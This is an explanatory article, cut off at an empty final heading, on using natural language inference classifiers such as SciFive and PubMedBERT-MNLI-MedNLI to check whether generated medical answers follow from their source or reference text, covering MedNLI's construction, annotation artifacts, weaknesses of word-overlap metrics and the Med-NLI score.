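# Using Natural Language Inference to Check Whether Generated Answers Follow from Their Context or Reference

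## What an entailment check is

An entailment check tests whether a machine-written text follows from a second text that the evaluator already trusts. A hospital might use a language model to answer questions about patient records and want to know how often the records support the answers. Clinicians could compare each answer with its record, but they don't have time to do this for thousands of answers. Evaluators therefore give both texts to a classifier, a model trained specifically to label how two texts relate.

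The underlying task is natural language inference (NLI), which older papers call recognising textual entailment. One text, the premise, counts as given. The other, the hypothesis, is under test. The hypothesis is entailed if it follows from the premise, contradictory if it conflicts with the premise, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. To build a clinical dataset named MedNLI, Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, showed clinicians the premise "Patient has type II diabetes" with a sample hypothesis for each label:

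| Label | Hypothesis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | "Patient suffers from a chronic condition" | Diabetes is a chronic condition |
| Neutral | "Patient has hypertension" | Many diabetics do, but the premise does not settle it |
| Contradictory | "The patient's insulin levels are normal without any medications" | It clashes with the diagnosis |

A label describes how the hypothesis relates to its premise, not the hypothesis alone. "Patient has hypertension" is neutral here, but a note of high blood pressure at every visit would entail it. The patient may well have hypertension, though "neutral" is easy to misread as "probably wrong". An endocrinologist could dispute the "contradictory" label in the last row, since insulin levels in early type II diabetes can be normal or even high, but the prompt treats the sentence as definitely false. The whole task involves judgements like this.

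### An everyday standard

In formal semantics, one text entails another only if the second is true in every possible circumstance where the first is. NLI uses a looser standard, which comes from the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of shared tests for research groups that began in 2005. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) defines a text T as entailing a hypothesis H if a human reading T would typically "infer that H is most likely true". In one of its examples, the text is a news item about a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. Strictly, he could have been wounded that May and died in 1994, but the annotators marked the pair as true because no ordinary reader would take the text that way.

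Ordinary readers also use what they already know. In the same dataset, the statement that Yemen is an Arab state also counts as entailing the hypothesis that its national language is Arabic. Dagan and colleagues told annotators to assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO, but to exclude highly specific facts, such as the price Yahoo paid for a particular firm. Later guidelines, NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), also required the hypothesis to follow from the text and the reader's knowledge together, without following from that knowledge alone.

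*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues) illustrates this limit with a report that boiling water spilled on Max's hand. Given common knowledge about boiling, the report entails that water hotter than 80 degrees Celsius spilled on his hand. It does not entail that water boils at 100 degrees, which is true but which readers already know without the report. By this test the Yemen pair looks doubtful, since anyone who knows which language Yemenis speak does not need the text.

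What counts as common knowledge depends on who is labelling. Romanov and Shivade told their clinicians to use their medical knowledge as well as common sense, so a premise that reports raised ALT and AST (two liver enzymes) entails abnormal liver function tests, which a lay reader would not know. Even two radiologists disagreed, mostly over whether a statement was "definitely true" or "maybe true". One would think of what generally holds, while the other would think of an exception, such as a patient who is lying or pregnant.

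*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) gives the example of a patient who reports a burning chest sensation, which a doctor may document as "heartburn" or interpret as gastroesophageal reflux disease. The paper argues that evaluators with too strict a definition of grounding penalise valid clinical inferences like these, whichever model does the judging. That seems right for heartburn, which restates the complaint. But reflux disease is a diagnosis, and an evaluator has to decide before running the check whether a diagnosis may count as following from a symptom.

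### From textual entailment to checks on generated text

The first RTE challenge offered 1,367 pairs and two possible verdicts, true and false. It included a form of answer checking, in which a question and a candidate answer were turned into a statement that a retrieved passage had to entail. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, describes the 2008 round, whose main task split the negative verdict into contradiction and unknown, giving the three labels used today. The best system got 68.5% of the three-way decisions right. Datasets of this size were too small to train neural networks well. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, released the Stanford corpus, SNLI, with 570,152 pairs. Crowd workers saw a photo's caption but not the photo. Using only the caption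 and what they knew about the world, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Captions describe simple visible scenes, so tense, belief and words like "should" hardly occur in them. To widen the range, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MultiNLI, with about 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including government reports, fiction and telephone calls. By 2019 and 2020 researchers were applying classifiers trained on such data to machine-written summaries, and Cattan and colleagues (2026) still describe textual entailment as the typical framing for finding unsupported content in generated text.

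Labels in these corpora depend on whether the two texts are about the same thing, and this affects every later use of the classifiers. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences that each report a sunken boat, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking; otherwise, the pair is neutral. SNLI largely avoids this problem because both sentences in a pair describe one photo. A classifier trained on such pairs will tend to assume that the two texts share a subject. That assumption is safe for an answer about the patient in the record, but unsafe when the record also covers the patient's mother.

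The other feature is that annotators often disagree about the labels. In the first RTE challenge, they agreed on roughly 80% of pairs. The organisers discarded the rest, then removed another 13% of the original pairs as possibly controversial, so a third of the pairs never reached the test. Nobody filters out the difficult cases in this way when real answers are checked. SNLI kept more of its hard cases. Among the pairs that went to five annotators, all five agreed on 58%, and agreement was weakest on neutral pairs.

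### Why evaluators turned away from word overlap

For most of two decades, researchers usually scored generated text by counting the words it shared with a human-written reference. The two standard scores, BLEU and ROUGE, count matching n-grams, which are runs of one or more consecutive words. BLEU mainly measures precision (how much of the output appears in the reference), and ROUGE mainly measures recall (how much of the reference appears in the output). Both remain common in medicine. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025), a review of 113 studies, found ROUGE in 74 and BLEU in 60.

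Take a reference answer about warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and an answer that differs from it by one word:

- Reference: "The patient should stop taking warfarin before surgery."
- Answer: "The patient should not stop taking warfarin before surgery."

The answer contains all eight words of the reference, so its ROUGE-1 recall, which counts single words, is 8/8. It also contains six of the reference's seven two-word runs, missing only "should stop", so its ROUGE-2 recall is 6/7, or 0.86. Yet it gives the opposite advice. A correct answer in other words, "Discontinue warfarin ahead of the operation", shares only "warfarin" and "the" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 2/8 and its ROUGE-2 recall is zero. With the reference as premise, a sound NLI classifier would label the first answer contradictory and the second entailed.

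*Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (Kané, Kocyigit et al., 2019) describes both failures in general terms. A summary can score high even when a few negation words reverse its meaning, and a faithful paraphrase can score low.

Newer metrics replace exact matching with a learned measure of similarity. BERTScore, the best known, compares words using numerical representations from a language model, so "stop" and "discontinue" count as similar. This improves the handling of paraphrases more than the handling of negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) gives an example of a negated sentence that still scores 0.67 on BLEURT-20, another learned metric. A medical retrieval study, *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, relies on BERTScore, BLEURT and ROUGE for its own results but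 warns that high scores can hide a swap of "left" for "right" or "no evidence of" for "evidence of".

Chen and Eger (2022) argue in *MENLI* that a text can be very similar to a reference and still be wrong. "5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia" is very similar to "50000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine", but useless as a translation of it. They tested whether metrics would correctly prefer a paraphrase of the reference in different words to a near-copy with one planted error, such as a negation or a changed number. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore performed at or below chance, while metrics built directly on NLI classifiers did far better. The size of the gap is partly due to the test design, because Chen and Eger chose paraphrases that looked unlike the reference. In a translation test with less demanding pairs, published by another group in 2022, the accuracy of newer metrics such as BERTScore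 was mostly above 95%. Chen and Eger also found that NLI metrics trailed the standard metrics on ordinary translation benchmarks, which have no planted errors, and that a combination of the two kinds worked best.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The probability of entailment from an NLI classifier correlated with the annotators' judgements at 0.43, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the ROUGE variants and 0.19 for BERTScore. A correlation of 0.43 is only moderate, but the classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences and applied here to whole articles.

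### Against a context or against a reference answer

The trusted text, which serves as the premise, can be a context or a reference answer. A context is the source passage or document the answer should be based on, such as the patient's record, and the check shows whether the answer stays within it. A reference answer is one that somebody has already accepted as correct, in which case the check shows whether the generated answer agrees with it.

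Checking an answer against its context and checking it against a reference call for different relations between the texts. Chen and Eger point out that an output and its reference should be equivalent, each entailing the other, whereas a source contains more than its summary and need only entail it. Suppose the record lists metformin and insulin, and the question is which diabetes drugs the patient takes. The answer "The patient takes metformin" follows from the record, but it does not entail the reference answer "metformin and insulin" because it leaves out insulin. A context check does not detect such gaps. Maynez and colleagues note that a system could easily exploit this by copying the first sentence of the source, which always passes. A summary that leaves out a critical negative finding also passes, and *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025) warns that a summary with this fault can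 also get a high ROUGE score.

An answer can match its reference but have no basis in its context. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) compared generated hospital discharge summaries with physicians' versions, and most of the facts in the physicians' versions had no identified support in the material the model received. For a general-purpose model, ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words two texts share in order, correlated at 0.49 with reproducing the reference's unsupported content and at 0.10 with recovering its supported content. A model that scores well against such a reference has partly guessed what the physician knew from other sources. A separate score for consistency with the evidence correlated only weakly with either quantity, since a summary can be consistent with the record but include different facts from those the physician chose.

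### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

An answer is faithful if the given context supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. An answer can be one without the other, for example when the context is wrong. Maynez and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean the opposite of faithfulness, so a summary contains a hallucination if it includes any span of words that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

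Maynez and colleagues divide hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source. For example, one article in their data named Sadiq Khan as a likely rival in the race for London mayor, but a summary called him a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source does not mention. Another summary of the same article correctly dated the election to 2016, though the article did not give the year. They call a correct addition like this a factual hallucination, and they were willing to accept such additions where they made for a better summary.

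*NLI to the Rescue* (Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya) maps these categories onto the NLI labels, treating intrinsic hallucinations as contradictory, extrinsic ones as neutral, and text without hallucination as entailed. To make the mapping fit, it defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, which is narrower than the original meaning. One of the original examples is a summary that calls Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues class it as intrinsic because it garbles what the article reports, but their stated objection is that the article does not confirm it, which is closer to neutral. The simpler split between content that conflicts with the source and content the source does not mention matches the labels without this adjustment.

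Content of the second kind varies widely in accuracy. In the BBC study, all three annotators marked at least one word as hallucinated in 73% of the best system's summaries, and in 77% of the sentences that journalists had written for the same articles. The researchers presumed the journalists' additions were true, because the journalists knew things that the body of the article left out. Over 90% of the machine-generated hallucinations were wrong. Those systems are long obsolete, and their error rates are a poor guide to current models, but a classifier given only the article still cannot tell a reporter's background knowledge from an invention.

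Many evaluators, including Cattan and colleagues, merge neutral and contradictory into one verdict, "not supported". This is enough to measure how much of an answer rests on its source. But the distinction is useful to a clinician deciding what to do about a flagged sentence, who would need to correct a dose that conflicts with the chart but look up one that the chart does not mention.

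## A biomedical T5 model as the classifier

SciFive is a language model for biomedical text, and one version of it can serve as the classifier in a medical entailment check. In *SciFive*, Phan, Anibal and colleagues (2021) took T5, a general-purpose language model, and trained it on biomedical research papers. They then trained it to label sentence pairs from MedNLI, the clinical dataset whose annotator instructions appear in the previous section. The Med-NLI score, a metric for medical answers covered in the next section, relies on a classifier of this kind. SciFive is more than five years old, and several general language models now score higher on MedNLI. It is still worth examining because the medical classifiers that evaluators use today were trained on the same dataset and probably have the same tendencies.

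### Turning a text generator into a classifier

T5 classifies by generating the label as text, whereas most NLI classifiers end in a small layer that outputs one number per label. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, treats every task as text in and text out, so one model with one training objective can translate, summarise and classify. For NLI, the input is a single string containing the task name, "premise:" followed by the first text, and "hypothesis:" followed by the second. In the paper's example, the premise is "I hate pigeons", the hypothesis is that the speaker's feelings towards pigeons are full of animosity, and the correct output is "entailment".

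T5 processes this string with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the string into numerical representations. Because the premise and hypothesis are in the same string, the representation of each word in the hypothesis can draw on every word in the premise. The decoder then generates the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The design doesn't restrict the output to the three labels, so the model could answer "hamburger", to use the paper's example. The T5 researchers would have counted such an answer as an error, but they never saw a trained model give one.

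Before teaching T5 any task, the researchers pre-trained it on web text with a gap-filling exercise. They removed 15% of the tokens at random, replaced each run of missing tokens with a single marker, and trained the model to output what was missing. From "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", for instance, they removed "for inviting" and "last". The exercise needs no human labels, so it can use enormous amounts of text. Pre-training raised the base model's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes NLI, from 66.2 to 83.3.

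Phan and colleagues ran the same exercise on abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and on full papers from its open archive, PubMed Central. To fill the gap in a sentence like "patients with atrial fibrillation received ___ to prevent stroke", a model has to learn which drugs are used for which diseases. That knowledge is useful for reading a clinical note, but a model can learn what papers usually report without learning to judge whether one text supports another.

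Weber, Altay and colleagues (2022), in *BIGBIO*, tested SciFive before any training on MedNLI. The large version averaged 66.7% on MedNLI, the same score a model would get by always answering "not entailed", because two thirds of the pairs are not entailed. SciFive was apparently doing something close to this, since Weber and colleagues report that it and T5 often gave the same answer to every prompt.

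The classifier therefore comes from fine-tuning, a second round of training on labelled examples. Phan and colleagues turned each MedNLI training pair into a string and trained SciFive to output the right label word. Their model card, *SciFive Pubmed+PMC Large on MedNLI*, gives the format as "mednli: sentence1: [premise] sentence2: [hypothesis]". In the card's example, the premise lists vital signs from an emergency department, including a heart rate of 73 and a blood pressure of 121/90, and the hypothesis is "The patient is hemodynamically stable". The premise has no word like "stable", so the model must have learned which readings are normal to label the pair correctly.

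Evaluators should copy that format exactly, because a model fine-tuned on one format has not been trained on any other. The T5 researchers found that the wording of the task prefix had little effect, but they were choosing a wording to train with. Evaluators should also keep to the length limits that Phan and colleagues set for MedNLI, which were 256 tokens for input and 12 for output. The input limit is enough for pairs of clinical sentences but not for a patient's record, so evaluators have to cut or split longer texts. A later section covers how.

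### Recovering a probability from the label words

A label on its own hides how close the decision was. An evaluator who wants to rank answers, or to accept only the clearest cases, needs a number, and T5's decoder produces one on the way to choosing a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and normally outputs the token with the highest. The evaluator can pick out the scores for the three label words, ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and convert them into probabilities with the softmax function:

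P(entailed) = exp(z_E) / (exp(z_E) + exp(z_N) + exp(z_C))

Here z_E, z_N and z_C are the scores for "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". If they are 4.0, 2.0 and 0.5, their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1.6, so the probability of entailment is 54.6 / 63.6, or 0.86. With scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, the model would still write "entailment", but the probability would be only 0.44. If the vocabulary splits a label word into several tokens, the evaluator has to add up the log-probabilities of those tokens or check that the first token is enough to tell the labels apart.

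Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas*, show that using T5's label probabilities improves accuracy over using its labels alone. WinoGrande is a test of common sense in which each sentence has a blank and two candidate words. The researchers built a premise and hypothesis from each candidate and had T5 label each pair. Sometimes T5 gave both pairs the same label, which left no way to choose. Comparing the probabilities of "entailment" settled these ties and raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.4% with the full training set, and from 65.7% to 71.8% with the smallest one.

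Most of that gain presumably came from breaking ties, which an evaluator with one answer and one source does not need to do. In answer checking, the scores let the evaluator choose how strict to be. But a softmax output of 0.86 does not mean the label has an 86% chance of being right, because softmax makes the three scores add up to one even when the input looks nothing like the training data.

### How clinicians built MedNLI

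SciFive learned to recognize entailment from MedNLI. Romanov and Shivade wanted a clinical equivalent of SNLI, the corpus of photo captions, but could not use crowd workers because patient records are confidential and labeling requires medical training. They took their premises from MIMIC-III, a database with about two million clinical notes on intensive-care patients. Shivade (2019) explains on the dataset's official page, *MedNLI*, that they used only notes on patients who had died, to reduce the privacy risk. Anyone who wants the data still has to complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement.

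The clinicians on the team judged Past Medical History to be the most informative section of a note. A program found these sections by their headings, split them into sentences and drew a random sample to use as premises. Following SNLI's method, a clinician wrote one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false sentence for each premise, using medical knowledge as well as common sense. In a sample record from the official page, the premise gives a creatinine level of 1.7, up from a baseline of 0.5, and entails the hypothesis "Patient has elevated Cr".

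Two radiologists first ran a pilot. They discarded 16 of 200 premises that contained nothing to draw an inference from, and wrote 552 pairs from the rest. Each then labelled the other's pairs without being told the intended label. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two more clinicians joined for the full dataset, and over six weeks the four of them wrote 14,049 pairs from 4,683 premises. Of these pairs, 11,232 are for training, 1,395 for development and 1,422 for testing. No premise appears in more than one of these sets.

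Nobody relabelled the pairs, for lack of time and money, so each pair's label in the final dataset is the one its author intended. If a clinician wrote a "definitely true" sentence that a colleague would have called "maybe true", the dataset does not record the disagreement.

This affects how to read the accuracy figures. On the test pairs, Phan and colleagues report:

| Model | Base size | Large size |
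|---|---|---|
| T5 | 83.9% | 83.8% |
| SciFive | up to 85.3% | 86.57% |

Making T5 larger did not help, but biomedical pre-training did, and it helped more at the larger size. The gap between the two large models is about 39 of the 1,422 test pairs. The difference is probably real, but modest for an extra round of training on the medical literature.

A kappa of 0.78 also suggests a ceiling on accuracy. If the three labels were about equally common in the pilot, the two radiologists agreed on roughly 85% of pairs, so SciFive-large matches the author's label about as often as a second doctor did. The model might be as good as a doctor at this task. But unlike the second radiologist, it was trained on thousands of sentences by the same few authors, and it could have learned how they write.

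### What a classifier can guess without the premise

Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, looked for such habits by training a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. Every premise comes with one hypothesis of each kind, so without the premise, a classifier should do no better than guessing, which gets 33.3%. Their classifier scored 62.6% on the test set. Romanov and Shivade had already reported a similar figure, 61.9%, but had not looked into the cause.

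Herlihy and Rudinger traced much of it to three habits. The percentages show how many of the pairs that fit each pattern carry its most common label:

| Habit | What the clinician writes | Example | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader term | A more general word for something in the premise | "Antibiotic" for clindamycin | Entailed, 45.2% |
| Probable cause | A plausible explanation for the patient's condition | Drug overdose, for altered mental status | Neutral, 57.8% |
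| Everything is fine | A denial of the problem, or a normal finding | "Normal heart rhythm" | Contradictory, 83.8% |

A doctor who has thousands of sentences to write and wants to finish will reuse wording that works. Intensive-care patients rarely have normal findings, so calling a finding "normal" is a quick way to write something false. Smoking and obesity are common enough that they might be true of nearly any patient.

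These habits differ a good deal in strength. Using a broader term is a weak clue, as 45% is not far above a third. The classifier did worst on entailed pairs, recognising 54% of them, compared with 73% of contradictory pairs. The "everything is fine" habit is therefore the main concern in an answer check. If a leaflet says that vision returns to normal within a week of the operation, a classifier that has learned to associate "normal" with contradiction could mark down an answer that repeats this.

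Herlihy and Rudinger also divided the dataset into easy and difficult parts. They trained 64 simple classifiers on random subsets, removed the pairs that these classifiers most reliably got right, and repeated the process. The premise-blind classifier's accuracy fell to 40% on the difficult pairs that remained, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common label. The method itself causes some of this drop, because it removes the pairs that simple classifiers get right. But the remaining pairs are a harder test, and a medical classifier that keeps most of its accuracy on them is more likely to be comparing the two texts.

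SciFive's 86.57% accuracy is far higher than the accuracy reached using only word patterns in the hypothesis, so a good part of it must come from something else, most likely from comparing the premise and hypothesis. These figures don't show how much SciFive also relies on those patterns, but evaluators can test for this directly, as a later section describes.

### Short notes and long answers

MedNLI's premises average 20.0 tokens and its hypotheses 5.8. The longest hypothesis has 20 tokens, fewer than many sentences in a chatbot's reply. Every pair is about one patient and uses the shorthand of hospital notes. For example, one premise begins "T1DM: x 7yrs, h/o DKA x 6", which means the patient has had type 1 diabetes for seven years and six episodes of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

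Generated medical answers look quite different. They run to paragraphs, usually address a patient or a student, and much of their content is general knowledge about a disease or drug rather than facts about a particular patient. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, describe such answers as conversational, hypothetical and dependent on conditions. For example, "If you are pregnant or have kidney disease, ask your doctor before taking ibuprofen" gives advice that applies only under a condition. MedNLI's clinicians had no reason to write sentences like this because they were describing a patient.

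Sources are also longer. In *FactEHR* (2024), a dataset for checking facts in clinical notes, progress notes average 1,510 tokens and discharge summaries average 2,253, with the longest summary at 7,264. Even without the answer, an average discharge summary is almost nine times the length that Phan and colleagues allowed in fine-tuning.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, tested the fine-tuned SciFive on a task closer to answer checking. They had language models answer biomedical questions with citations to PubMed articles, and had medical doctors judge whether the citations supported each statement. They compared several automatic judges with the doctors on whether all the cited articles together fully supported a statement, and on whether a single cited article supported it at least in part.

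| Judge | Full support, kappa with doctors | At least partial support, kappa with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SciFive fine-tuned on MedNLI | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| UltraMedical (medical language model) | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (general) | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o (general) | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The doctors' agreement with each other was 0.83 on the first question and 0.66 on the second. SciFive is far below that, and below general models small enough to run on a single graphics card.

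The comparison puts SciFive at a slight disadvantage. Wang and colleagues cite up to three abstracts per statement, which they estimate take up about 1,000 tokens, roughly four times the length SciFive was trained on. SciFive also has no label for partial support. An evaluator who gave it one short passage and one short claim at a time might get better results. Still, Wang and colleagues set up the task much as an evaluator with little time would, and a high score on MedNLI did not carry over to that task.

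### Which classifier evaluators choose now

PubMedBERT-MNLI-MedNLI is a common choice among recent medical studies that use a trained NLI classifier. Like other BERT models, it has an encoder but no decoder, so it outputs three label scores directly, without having to recover them from words. It was pre-trained on PubMed, then fine-tuned on MultiNLI (MNLI) and MedNLI. *Natural Language Processing for Aligning Readings with Learning Objectives* (2026) uses it to check whether research abstracts support the learning objectives of a dental course, and takes the probability of entailment as an "evidence support" score. *MedHal* (2025) includes it as a baseline for detecting medical hallucinations. An earlier project on long medical answers, *OLAPH* (2024), fine-tuned a similar model, BioBERT, on SNLI, MultiNLI and MedNLI. The stated reason was that medical researchers could run the model themselves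 without paying for access to GPT-4.

In 2018, there was a strong case for training on medical text. Romanov and Shivade found that a model trained on SNLI or on a single genre of MultiNLI got only 44% to 49% of MedNLI's test pairs right. The same model trained on MedNLI got 73.5%. SNLI is built from photo captions, which don't contain medical abbreviations or lab values. General classifiers have improved since then. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) reports that accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 86.7% for the large version of BERT in 2018 to 91.1% for the large version of DeBERTa, a later model of the same type. Evaluators also use general classifiers on health text. For example, *Empathy by Design* (2025) averages entailment scores from a general-purpose NLI classifier to compare answers for caregivers with reference answers.

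The choice between the two kinds can decide the result of an evaluation. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, ran four classifiers on the same material. Pritam Deka had himself released PubMedBERT-MNLI-MedNLI. The premise was a trusted passage of evidence about a health claim, the hypothesis was a passage that a language model had generated about the same claim, and the figures average 150 runs of about 1,700 pairs each:

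| Classifier | Entailed | Neutral | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT-MedNLI (biomedical) | 67.2% | 9.4% | 23.4% |
| PubMedBERT-MNLI-MedNLI (biomedical) | 51.7% | 6.6% | 41.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (general, two labels only) | 24.5% | n/a | n/a |
| RoBERTa-large-MNLI (general) | 7.6% | 71.4% | 21.1% |

Depending on the classifier, an evaluator could report that trusted evidence supports two thirds of the generated passages or fewer than one in twelve. Deka and Singh call the biomedical classifiers more permissive and advise reporting results from several classifiers. Their description is incomplete, because the biomedical classifiers hardly ever output "neutral", and PubMedBERT-MNLI-MedNLI also found twice as many contradictions as RoBERTa.

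MedNLI itself may explain this. Its neutral hypotheses tend to introduce a new condition, such as hypertension in a patient with diabetes. A generated passage that stays on the topic of the claim does not do this, so a classifier that learned MedNLI's pattern would be unlikely to label it neutral. MedNLI's clinicians were also told to use their medical knowledge, which makes more hypotheses count as entailed. Two human annotators judged whether the trusted evidence supported the generated passage in 100 cases, but the table only counts each classifier's labels. It does not compare them with the human judgements, so it cannot show which classifier was most accurate. RoBERTa, at 7.6%, could be far too strict for text full of medical paraphrase.

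The third option is to give the same task to a general language model. On MedNLI's English pairs, *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports 88.6% for GPT-5-mini, 87.6% for GPT-4.1 and 80.8% for GPT-4o. *HealMed* (2026) reports 88.7% for Gemma-3-27B-it, an open model that had no MedNLI examples in its prompt, although its score drops to 57.3% when the pairs are in Zulu. All of the English scores except GPT-4o's are above SciFive's 86.57%, so models without SciFive's specialised training now reach the same level. Differences of a point or two among the best models mean very little, because single labels put a ceiling on this test.

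A prompt can also state the standard of entailment, whereas a trained classifier's standard is fixed by its training data. The prompt in *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a tool for checking biomedical answers claim by claim, defines the three labels and forbids any knowledge from outside the supplied passages. MedNLI's instruction is the opposite, but forbidding outside knowledge is usually better for checking faithfulness. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to judge whether cited observations supported a model's claims, and its judgments matched those of physicians on 91.3% of 300 claims. Most disagreements involved small medical inferences. For example, one source advised against a drug when eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30, and the claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose change.

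Language models have a problem similar to the one Deka and Singh found. *MedRAGChecker* gave identical pairs and the same prompt to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They agreed on 96.2% of labels for PubMedQA, whose questions come from research abstracts, but on only 32.1% for MedRedQA, whose questions and answers come from an online medical forum. The lower figure is about what random labeling would produce. An evaluator who uses a hosted model also depends on its owner to keep that version available, and needs permission to send patient data to it.

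For a new evaluation of long answers in English, a capable general language model given an explicit definition of support now looks like the better default, and a small open model can run inside a hospital's own network. *Med-V1* (2026) offers a middle option, small language models built to check biomedical claims against the abstracts of cited articles. Trained classifiers are still cheaper. When Wang and colleagues used a light medical NLI model instead of a language model to pick which articles to cite, the share of fully supported statements barely changed (65.4% against 65.8%), but the share of relevant citations fell from 61.0% to 55.1%. That loss could be acceptable to someone screening a million short claims.

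## The Med-NLI score, worked through

Ji, Yu and colleagues introduced the Med-NLI score in *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection* (2023) to measure how well medical answers agree with trusted text. They used SciFive, the biomedical T5 model described above, to label answers from five language models on five sets of medical questions. The five language models are long obsolete, and we can't use their scores to judge current ones. The paper is still useful because it gives scores for whole answers and for single sentences, along with human ratings for some of the same systems.

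Vicuna, Alpaca-LoRA and the 2023 version of ChatGPT were general models. The other two, MedAlpaca and Robin-medical, had extra training on medical text. One question set, PubMedQA, has questions based on the titles of research articles. The context is the article's abstract, and the reference answer comes from the abstract's conclusion. The other four sets (MedQuAD, MEDIQA2019, LiveMedQA2017 and MASH-QA) mostly pair health questions with passages that annotators copied from reliable websites.

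The models received only the question and answered from what they had learned in training. Ji and colleagues then compared the answers with trusted texts that the models had not been given. A hospital system that answers from a patient's record could score low because it misread the record, but these models had no source to misread. The trusted texts stand in for the medical facts, so the entailment check serves as a factuality check.

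### From labels to numbers

At the whole-answer level, SciFive gives each answer one label, which counts as 1 for entailed, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradictory. At the sentence level, it labels each sentence separately on the same scale.

One of the questions was whether Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition, is inherited. The reference answer is that it is inherited in an autosomal dominant manner, and that each child of an affected person has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A model answered that it is not inherited. Ji and colleagues print this answer as an example of a factual error but do not give SciFive's labels for it, so the labels below are only illustrative:

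| Text checked | Label | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | Contradictory | −1 |
| "Noonan syndrome is not inherited." | Contradictory | −1 |
| "It is a genetic mutation that occurs sporadically." | Neutral | 0 |

The whole answer gets −1, and its two sentences average −0.5. The last label is debatable. Some people with Noonan syndrome have a new mutation that neither parent carries, and the reference does not rule this out. But a reader who takes the sentence to be about every case would label it contradictory, which would make the sentence average −1 too. Scoring the sentence alone also makes "it" ambiguous.

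Padding also changes the sentence average. If the model had added three neutral sentences advising the reader to see a doctor, the average would have risen from −0.5 to −0.2, even though the answer would be just as wrong.

Very different answers can get a label of 0. Ji and colleagues read 250 answers and sorted the bad ones into three groups: answers that conflict with the facts, answers unrelated to the question, and answers that stay on topic but don't answer the question. One model responded to a question about repeat heart surgery in people over 80 with advice on using vitamin C to stop smoking. That response should be labeled neutral against an article about heart surgery, but so should a correct and relevant statement that the article doesn't include.

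### What a single average leaves out

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and six answers are entailed, two are neutral and two are contradictory. The average label is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. A model with four entailed answers, six neutral ones and no contradictory ones also averages 0.4. A clinician would see these two models quite differently, because only the first conflicts with the evidence, in a fifth of its answers.

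The average label is the share of entailed answers minus the share of contradictory ones. Because the three shares add up to one, an average of s means the contradictory share can be anywhere from zero to (1 − s) / 2. For an average of 0.4, the range is zero to 30%. ChatGPT's whole-answer score on PubMedQA was 0.5850. If that is an average of labels, up to 20.75% of its answers could have contradicted the trusted text.

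Reporting the shares separately solves this. *MedRAGChecker*, the claim-by-claim tool from the previous section, gives one figure for entailed claims and another for contradicted ones. The table shows its results for three biomedical models, averaged over four question sets and using only the labels from its small NLI checkers. The last column subtracts the contradicted share from the entailed share, which is the result that averaging the labels would give.

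| Model | Entailed | Contradicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 67.3% | 24.3% | 43.0 |
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 62.3% | 20.7% | 41.6 |
| Meditron3-8B | 52.7% | 14.6% | 38.1 |

By this difference, the three models are close, with Med42 slightly ahead. But Med42 contradicts its evidence on about ten more claims per hundred than Meditron3 does. For advice about drug doses, many evaluators would prefer Meditron3, which makes fewer supported claims but also fewer contradicted ones.

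### Details missing from the paper

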